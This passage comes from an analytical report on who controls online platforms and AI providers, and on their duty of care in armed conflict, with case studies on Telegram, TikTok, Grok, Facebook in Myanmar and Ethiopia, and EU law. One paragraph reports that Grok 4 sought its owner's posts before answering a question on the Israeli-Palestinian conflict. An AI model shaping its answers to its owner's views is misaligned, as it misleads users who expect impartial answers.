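Avdieieva also considered the penalties disproportionate. If YouTube failed to remove one video, state employees might lose Google Docs and even Android phones, because the ban extended to related services. The regulator could also fine a platform for each post it left up, without a judge reviewing the decision. She suggested that if the aim was to restrict Telegram, Ukraine should consider its sanctions law, which can target a single company for stated reasons.

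Ukraine already used sanctions in 2017 to block two Russian networks, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki. In Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Telegram in Ukraine*, Kniazhytskyi says that their audience fell sharply, although people could still reach them with a VPN. But those were Russian companies under Russian law, so Ukraine did not have to prove that a foreign service was secretly under Russian control. The European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on a complaint about the block.

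Danylo Hetmantsev, who heads parliament's finance committee, objects that Telegram's opponents want to do "the same thing Russia does to it", according to UNN's *Opposition tries to ban Telegram, following Russian scenario*. This exaggerates what the committee's bill would do. The bill doesn't provide for a nationwide block, and Ukraine is not pushing people onto a state-backed messenger. In UNN's *The balance of security and freedom*, Kniazhytskyi says he doesn't believe Ukraine could block Telegram quickly anyway.

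The objection would be stronger if parliament amended the bill. Mykyta Poturaiev, who chairs the committee, wants warnings, then rising fines and finally a block, though without the expensive filtering equipment Russia uses. Fines for individual posts without a judge's review also resemble Russian practice too closely.

Ihor Rozkladai, a Ukrainian media lawyer who supports the idea of regulation, doubts that Telegram will cooperate. He thinks the realistic gain from regulation is a clear legal basis for keeping Telegram out of the public sector. That would be useful, but it would do little to stop teenagers from being recruited on their own phones.

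### Changing TikTok's owner by law

The United States went further with TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok's US business or lose access to app stores and hosting services. Officials feared that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. Under the law, ownership of at least 20% by people or companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea is enough for an app to count as controlled by a foreign adversary. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline, and President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement.

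The TikTok deal closed on 22 January 2026. A new American joint venture took responsibility for US users' data, content moderation and the security of the recommendation algorithm. The software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, each hold 15%. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake, just under the legal limit, and the advertising and shopping businesses. It also licenses its algorithm to the venture, which is to retrain it on American data that Oracle stores.

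The law clearly changed the legal owner and moved the data to an American company's servers. The algorithm's independence is harder to judge, since ByteDance designed it and still earns money from the app. The law requires a sale to end any cooperation on the algorithm, but lets the president decide whether a deal meets that condition.

In this sale, as in VKontakte's, a state forced out an owner it distrusted and the shares went to investors it found acceptable. Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is an ally of Trump. The important difference is that Congress voted on the American law in public and ByteDance could challenge it in court. Those safeguards protect against an arbitrary sale, but they don't stop a government from pressuring the new owners later.

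### Chinese models and Chinese customers

Several governments have treated DeepSeek much as Ukraine treated Telegram. Australia banned its products from federal government devices in February 2025, and Czech authorities restricted them in July. The Czech warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if they are run locally without contact with the company's servers. But a local copy keeps whatever slant DeepSeek's training gave it, so a ministry could protect its data and still get distorted answers about Taiwan.

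The TikTok law is a poor fit for chat assistants because it covers apps where users can see content that other users created, and an assistant normally answers one person in private. A government that wanted to force the sale of a foreign AI provider would probably need a new law.

Some AI providers also apply ownership tests to their customers. Anthropic's rule against majority Chinese-owned companies counts both direct and indirect ownership. Anthropic said such companies could face legal demands to share data or help intelligence services. The rule uses ownership to estimate a government's leverage over a company, which an outsider can't measure.

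Shareholding is only a rough guide to influence. A company that is 49% Chinese-owned passes Anthropic's test but would fail the 20% test in the TikTok law. Neither percentage reflects the power of the state-backed investor that has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and can appoint one of its three directors. A strict ownership rule also excludes harmless firms, such as a Singapore translation agency with a Chinese parent.

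Customers of American providers have reason to ask the same questions. In March 2025, when Washington paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukrainian users' access to a US government service that supplied its images. Maxar's owners had not changed, and the suspension did not require them to be hostile to Ukraine. A Ukrainian ministry that relies on an American AI model similarly depends on decisions made in Washington.

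### Grok, X and Starlink under one owner

xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Elon Musk's group now holds Grok, X and Starlink together, and Ukraine's army relies on Starlink for communications. A government that wants something from Grok can therefore look for leverage elsewhere in the group, as Brazil did when it took money from Starlink to pay X's fines. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies during a public quarrel. For SpaceX, which launches military satellites, that was a serious threat.

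The group can also put pressure on governments without threatening them, if officials fear what its owner might do. A Ukrainian official who wanted to fine xAI for a false answer about the war would have to consider how Musk might react and how Ukraine's army would manage without Starlink. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during its 2022 counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

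An owner's opinions can also affect answers without an order. In July 2025, users asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict before replying. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should look for the company's or Musk's views, and the company changed the model's instructions. If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to agree with its owner, but a reader would still have received an answer shaped by his opinions. Users could see this only because the record of Grok's searches was visible.

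### Cloud companies and investors

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it supplied OpenAI's computing and had invested billions. It offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The offer helped to reverse the board's decision. Altman returned within five days and most of the directors left.

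Amazon and Google are Anthropic's main cloud suppliers and are also among its investors. Both have large Pentagon contracts, which gave Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors much of its force. If they had obeyed the ban, Anthropic might have lost the servers that run Claude for its ordinary customers. The ban was unlawful, but a supplier afraid of losing its contracts might have complied before a court ruled.

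MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that bought part of TikTok's US business, has also invested in the competing AI providers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A provider that wants more money from the fund later has a reason to avoid offending it, including in how its model answers questions about a war in Yemen or Sudan, where the Emirates has been involved. A small stake doesn't let MGX dictate those answers, but nobody outside the provider would see a decision made to avoid offending the fund.

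### Disclosures that would test a claim of independence

Companies usually answer doubts about their independence with statements that outsiders can't check. Telegram's transparency report, for instance, showed no data requests from Russia, which Mediazona found implausible. More useful disclosures would differ for each kind of control.

| Kind of control | What a company should disclose | What could still stay hidden |
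|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Shareholders, their votes, large lenders and any right to turn debt into shares | Private promises between investors |
| Day-to-day control | Each state's demands and the company's response, and changes to a model's instructions on political subjects | Informal requests, and slant from training |
| Control of infrastructure | Hosts and network contractors, what each can access, and an independent technical audit | Access that a contractor abuses later |
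| Leverage over the owner | Government contracts, other major businesses and criminal charges | Threats to the owner or his family |

Infrastructure is the easiest to check because outsiders can test some of it themselves. Symbolic Software examined the traffic Telegram's apps send without needing the company's permission. An AI provider's customers can't see inside its data centres, so they would need an auditor with access and the right to publish unwelcome findings. Publishing a full list of contractors could help attackers, so a provider could give the details to the auditor and publish only the countries involved and the kind of access each contractor has.

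Leverage over an owner is the hardest kind of control to detect, because an owner under threat may be too frightened to reveal it. How a company behaves when refusing a demand would hurt it is better evidence than any statement. Durov has refused to satisfy Russia, and as a result Telegram has lost about half its daily audience there and he has become a wanted man. His refusal is good evidence that the Kremlin doesn't control his decisions now. It is much weaker evidence of what he might do for the Emirates, where no comparable dispute has become public. It also doesn't rule out surveillance through a contractor, which could happen without Durov's consent or knowledge.

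## The duty of care in armed conflict

A company can be unprepared for a war even if it is independent of every government and no belligerent puts pressure on its owners. In early 2015, when Facebook had millions of users in Myanmar, only two of the people reviewing problem posts for it spoke Burmese, according to a 2018 Reuters investigation.

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps against harm it can foresee. For an online service, it concerns systems and preparations, such as which languages the staff can read, what the algorithms promote and how soon somebody looks at an urgent warning. Liability for a single post or answer is narrower and concerns whether the company has to remove it or pay compensation for it.

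Suppose two providers' AI assistants each direct a family onto a mined road. Provider A had tested its assistant in the local language and connected it to current warnings, and it corrected the answer within an hour of the first complaint. Provider B had never tested its assistant in that language and had nobody reading complaints. Under a duty of care, A is probably not at fault, but B was at fault even before the family asked. A court that looked only at the answers might treat the two providers alike.

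### Heightened due diligence

The most widely accepted version of this duty comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, every company should find out how its business may harm people, prevent or reduce that harm, and report what it has done. They are not a treaty, so no court can fine a company merely for ignoring them.

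*Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a training guide for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), explains that what a company should do about a harm depends on its connection with it. A company that causes harm by itself should stop and remedy it. A company that contributes to harm should end and remedy its contribution and press the others involved to do the same. If the harm is only linked to its product, the company should use its influence over those responsible. An AI provider causes harm if its assistant invents an evacuation route, and contributes to harm if the assistant repeats a channel's false accusation against a shopkeeper. It is at least linked to harm if a business customer uses its product to build a recruitment bot for a militia.

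Companies in conflict areas also have to consider how they affect the fighting. UNDP and the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights published a guide to this "heightened" due diligence in 2022. It applies in wars, in widespread violence that falls short of war, and in places with warning signs such as militia recruitment, hate speech against particular groups or the closure of websites. A company that means to be impartial can still make a conflict worse without knowing it. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a short summary of the guide, concludes that "business is never neutral". This is true of a company's effects, but its rules can still be impartial.

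Miller and colleagues divide the process into eight steps:

1. Analyse the conflict, including its causes, the groups involved and what might trigger more violence.
2. Identify how the business affects people's rights and the conflict.
3. Rank those effects by severity.
4. Plan how to deal with them.
5. Check the plan with the people it affects and against the analysis of the conflict.
6. Carry out the plan and build it into the company's ordinary procedures.
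7. Tell the people concerned what the company has done.
8. Repeat the process as the conflict changes.

Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. A provider should deal with a false evacuation route that may reach only fifty people before a misplaced border on a map that may reach a million, because some of the fifty may die, while the map can be corrected the next day. The conflict can also make a harm more severe than it looks. An assistant that gives good advice about shelters in the majority's language but poor advice in a minority's endangers the minority and may deepen its resentment.

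The fifth step guards against remedies that cause new harm. If a provider stopped its assistant from discussing a besieged town, the assistant would spread fewer rumours, but residents could no longer ask it where to find water.

### The laws of war and human rights law

The Guiding Principles also ask companies in conflict areas to respect the laws of war. ARTICLE 19 points out that this responsibility exists whether or not the local government meets its own obligations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these laws, holds that they apply to business activities linked to hostilities. Miller and colleagues warn that staff who break these laws, or help others to, risk criminal or civil liability. Helping an army choose targets is clearly linked to hostilities, and translating the enemy's intercepted messages for it probably is,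 but telling civilians where to find a shelter is not.

In 2023 an advisory board convened by the ICRC recommended that technology companies separate, where feasible, the infrastructure they provide to armed forces from the infrastructure civilians use. A civilian building can lose its protection from attack when an army uses it. If one data centre ran both an army's targeting model and a hospital's AI assistant, the enemy might have a lawful reason to strike it, and a strike would also cut off the hospital's assistant.

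Lawyers disagree about whether disabling a computer system without physically damaging it counts as an "attack" under the laws of war. ARTICLE 19 argues that it should. If it does, the rules that protect civilians from attack would also forbid an army's hackers from shutting down a hospital's AI assistant.

Human rights law limits what governments may order companies to remove. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction on speech must have a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. Governments can suspend part of this protection in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only temporarily and as far as the emergency strictly requires. The covenant also obliges states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to violence against national, racial or religious groups. A careful company therefore has to remove calls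 to attack a group without also removing reports that merely embarrass an army.

### Facebook in Myanmar

From August 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. UN investigators reported a year later that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. They did not measure how much violence the posts had caused, but called for an independent study of it. A report commissioned by Facebook also concluded that the company had not done enough, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide*. Facebook removed the army chief's account only in August 2018, on the day the investigators published their main findings.

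Two Rohingya women sued Meta for $150 billion on behalf of refugees (Courthouse News, *Meta faces appeal of $150 billion hate speech lawsuit*, 2025). They argued that Meta had a duty of care not to injure others and breached it by designing Facebook to promote posts that incited violence. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because they had missed the two-year time limit. The woman who began the case had fled after soldiers detained her father in 2012, but she did not sue until 2021.

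On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, holding that Section 230, the American safe harbour law, barred the claims. The women had described Facebook's algorithm as a badly designed product. The court replied that "matching users with content is publishing conduct", which Section 230 protects. It added that the women had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated posts against the Rohingya differently from any others. It also refused to apply the law of Myanmar, which has no equivalent of Section 230.

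The women also complained that people in Myanmar could not report posts to Facebook in their own language. This complaint came closest to a duty of care, because a company can add a reporting button in Burmese without judging any particular post. The judges did not decide it, holding that the women had forfeited the argument because their lawyers had mentioned it only once in their opening brief.

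All three judges nevertheless wanted the full court to reconsider how far Section 230 extends. Two of them would limit it to traditional publishing decisions, such as whether to print or withdraw something, and exclude recommendations. The third, Judge Ryan Nelson, agreed that courts had read the law too broadly but doubted that Facebook was a "product" under California law. Goldman objects, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, that choosing what to highlight is one of the main things any publisher does. He is right about that, but his argument wouldn't protect a company that gives users no way to report a threat in their own language.

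The women have asked the full court to hear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Even if the full court reads Section 230 more narrowly, the women may still lose because they sued too late. The April ruling would protect an AI provider less than it protects Meta, because an AI provider's system writes its own answers.

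### Facebook in Ethiopia

Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, was living outside Tigray when war broke out between the region's leaders and the Ethiopian government in November 2020. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the government. Users called him a snake, and some urged others to act quickly. The posts also revealed his home address, according to *Court gives go-ahead for landmark case to stop Facebook spreading murder* (Katiba Institute, 2025). Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him dead (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

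A moderator who could read the posts didn't need to know the professor's politics to see the danger, because threats beside a home address are alarming whichever side the person supports.

His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International adviser who says false posts about him have made it unsafe to return to Ethiopia. They want a $2.4 billion restitution fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*. They also accuse Meta of discrimination, saying it protects users elsewhere better than those in Africa.

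Meta replied that it was not a Kenyan company and had no employees in Kenya, and that under Facebook's terms of service, disputes go to American courts. The High Court of Kenya refused to dismiss the case in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). The judge held that decisions by moderators working in Kenya might have affected people's rights outside the country, and that this fell within the court's jurisdiction. He also asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges to hear the case.

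Kenyan judges dismiss a case without a trial only when it is plainly hopeless, so the ruling does not establish that Meta did anything wrong. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026. By then the case was almost four years old, and the truce that ended the Tigray war had collapsed.

Some of the evidence suggests that Meta could have foreseen the danger. Nearly a year before the war, the UN's expert on freedom of expression, David Kaye, urged social media companies to give Ethiopian organisations a fast way to report dangerous posts. Meta later had "trusted partners" in the country, but some complained that it was complacent about their reports. One remembered staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". Gathimba, who is strongly critical of Meta, adds that Facebook often preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful posts because removals would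 have reduced engagement, which it wanted to increase. If the judges accept this account, Meta's failure was more in how it designed and staffed the whole system than in missing one post.

The ruling could also matter to AI providers, who employ contractors in Kenya. OpenAI once paid Sama, the firm that moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, to label harmful text. If such workers' decisions affect a chatbot's answers about a neighbouring war, a Kenyan court might accept a similar claim. But a rule that depends on where moderators work gives companies a reason not to hire them in the region, where people are most likely to understand its languages. Sama stopped moderating for Meta three months after the professor's son sued.

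### Duties in EU law

EU law turns parts of this duty into enforceable rules. Under article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must assess the "systemic risks" their services create in the EU at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, public debate, elections and public security. The assessment must account for regional and linguistic differences. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks. Independent auditors check each company every year, and the European Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

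These duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should cover everything from the model's training data to the sources it ranks and cites. During a war, OpenAI would then have to check whether ChatGPT relied on a belligerent's websites in languages with few independent sources, and address any such reliance.

Article 36 of the DSA, which lawmakers added after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, covers crises that seriously threaten public security or health in the EU. The preamble gives armed conflict as an example. The Commission can require a company to examine whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures and report back. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. The company chooses the measures, although the Commission can ask it to review them.

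The EU's AI Act applies to the models themselves. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models concern those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The act as adopted let the Commission enforce them from August 2026, and gave providers until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

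A code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 concentrates on four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A provider would therefore have to test whether its model could help someone attack a power station. A false answer about who shelled a village would seldom count as one of these dangers, unless it were part of large-scale manipulation.

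The AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a provider sells a model to the public and also adapts it for an army, the Act still covers the public version but not the army's system. EU governments understandably wanted to keep control of defence, but the exemption leaves military uses of AI, including the deadliest, to the laws of war and the provider's contract.

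| Rule | What it would ask of an assistant in wartime | Its main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Analyse the conflict, deal with the gravest harms first and remedy them | No regulator enforces them |
| DSA articles 34 and 35 | Assess risks such as poor answers in some languages, and reduce them | They cover risks in the EU, and only very large services |
| DSA article 36 | Examine its part in a crisis, act and report back | The crisis has to threaten the EU |
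| AI Act | Test for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents | It exempts purely military systems and covers few ordinary errors |

The geographical limits would leave out most people in a war zone. An assistant's false answer to a Ukrainian refugee in Warsaw is a risk in the EU, but the same answer to her brother in Kharkiv is one only if it has effects inside the EU. The Rohingya and the Tigrayans would have had even less protection. The UN principles are the only rules in the table that would have covered them in full, and no regulator enforces those.

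### A provider's first month after an invasion

Suppose one country invades another on 1 March. A provider's assistant has two million users in the invaded country. Most of them write in the national language, but 300,000 use a minority language that people also speak across the border.

On 1–2 March, the provider asks the assistant 200 questions in each language about shelters, first aid and border crossings, and people who know the country check the answers. Eight are wrong in the national language (4%) and 36 in the minority language (18%). If minority speakers ask 5,000 such questions a day, about 900 answers will be wrong. The provider can't retrain the model in two days, so it has the assistant link directly to current warnings in the minority language instead of writing its own directions.

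From 3 to 5 March, the provider ranks sources by how accurate they have been, how close they are to events and whether they correct mistakes. It applies the same criteria to both governments. An army's statement is weaker evidence of what happened than of what the army claims. A ministry may issue reliable air-raid warnings but unreliable casualty figures, so a single score for it would be too crude. If the invader and the local council announce different evacuation routes from an occupied town, the assistant should show both, say who issued each and add any independent information about mines or fighting.

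By 8 March, if nobody has established who fired a missile, the assistant says so in its first sentence and gives the time of its newest source. Assistants have judged new pictures badly before fact-checkers examined them, so this one describes what a picture shows without declaring it real or fake. The provider limits these warnings to doubtful claims because people would soon ignore a warning on every answer.

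From the first day of a conflict, staff who read the languages of both sides are on call day and night to deal with misuse. The most urgent cases involve a named person. If several accounts ask where a particular teacher lives and call her a traitor, the assistant refuses to answer, and an employee checks within the hour whether she is in danger. One person asking for a teacher's address may only want to send her a parcel, so the pattern across accounts matters more than a single request, and only the provider can see that pattern.

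Throughout the month, the provider keeps each version of the assistant's instructions and source rankings, along with complaints and the answers that prompted them. It does not keep every conversation, because a belligerent could demand them. If a user uploads a video of a strike, the assistant explains how to send the original to war crimes investigators. Preserved records may be needed as evidence years later. After Facebook deleted accounts linked to Myanmar's army, The Gambia asked an American court to make the company hand over their contents for its genocide case against Myanmar. Facebook had kept the contents but resisted the request.

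On 31 March, the provider publishes what it changed, which governments asked for changes and how it responded, but withholds details that would help people get around its safeguards. It also repeats the language test with new questions, since the assistant may have improved only on the old ones. The error rate in the minority language has fallen from 18% to 7%, still above the 4% rate in the national language.

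A small company could not do all of this, and Miller and colleagues accept that the effort should match a company's size and risks. But it could still test the assistant in its users' main languages, read urgent complaints and switch off directions it can't check. A provider with users in a hundred countries would have to start hiring people who know the language before an invasion, when the warning signs appear, as Kaye recommended for Ethiopia.

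### Censorship and favouritism

A duty to reduce "risks to public security" can become a duty to please governments. Officials largely decide what counts as a risk, and a company is more likely to pay a fine for removing too little than for removing too much. In October 2023, three days after Hamas attacked Israel, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton gave Elon Musk 24 hours to respond to a letter about illegal content and disinformation on X. Digital rights organisations objected that he had conflated illegal content with disinformation, much of which is legal.

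The advice can also favour a belligerent by accident. Kaye wanted companies to have rapid channels for local organisations and to keep in regular contact with the Ethiopian authorities. Within a year those authorities were at war, and a company that had followed his advice would have been in regular contact with only one side.

The UN deliberately takes sides in its guidance on unlawful wars, asking companies to "avoid or mitigate connections to the war efforts of the aggressor", according to Hogan Lovells' *New UN guidance on how businesses should ensure respect for human rights*. The campaign group B4Ukraine goes further. Its *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine* lists public support for Ukraine's democracy and territorial integrity among the steps companies should take. An AI provider can easily justify refusing to help an invading army plan attacks, and this needn't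 affect how its assistant answers civilians. Publicly supporting Ukraine is riskier, because Russians who doubt their government's account may then dismiss the assistant as partisan.

Defenders of a duty of care can reply that a regulator can check how a company works without dictating its assistant's answers. An auditor doesn't have to decide who shelled a railway station to find out whether a provider tested its assistant in each language, how long urgent reports waited, and whether the provider applied the same source rules to both armies. Article 36 of the DSA similarly leaves the choice of measures to the company.

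This reply is mostly right, but accuracy tests need an answer key, and whoever writes the key has some power over the answers. A provider can limit that power by publishing the key and testing only facts that independent evidence has established. For disputed events, it can use the test of swapping the two armies' names, which needs no key.

Audits can also reward companies for paperwork. Meta had trusted partners in Ethiopia, so an auditor who only counted them would have been satisfied. A better audit would send test reports through the partners' channel and measure how long Meta took to act. Outside researchers can help too. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that article 40 of the DSA will let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI about systemic risks, and will give others, including non-profit organisations, a right to publicly accessible data.

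A government can still make demands in private, so a provider should log every official request to change its answers and test each one against the human rights standard that ARTICLE 19 wants to apply in wartime. An order to withhold the position of an air-defence battery for a week might well be lawful, necessary and proportionate, but an order to stop mentioning civilian deaths would not be. If a government gave the second order, the log would let an auditor see whether the provider had obeyed it.
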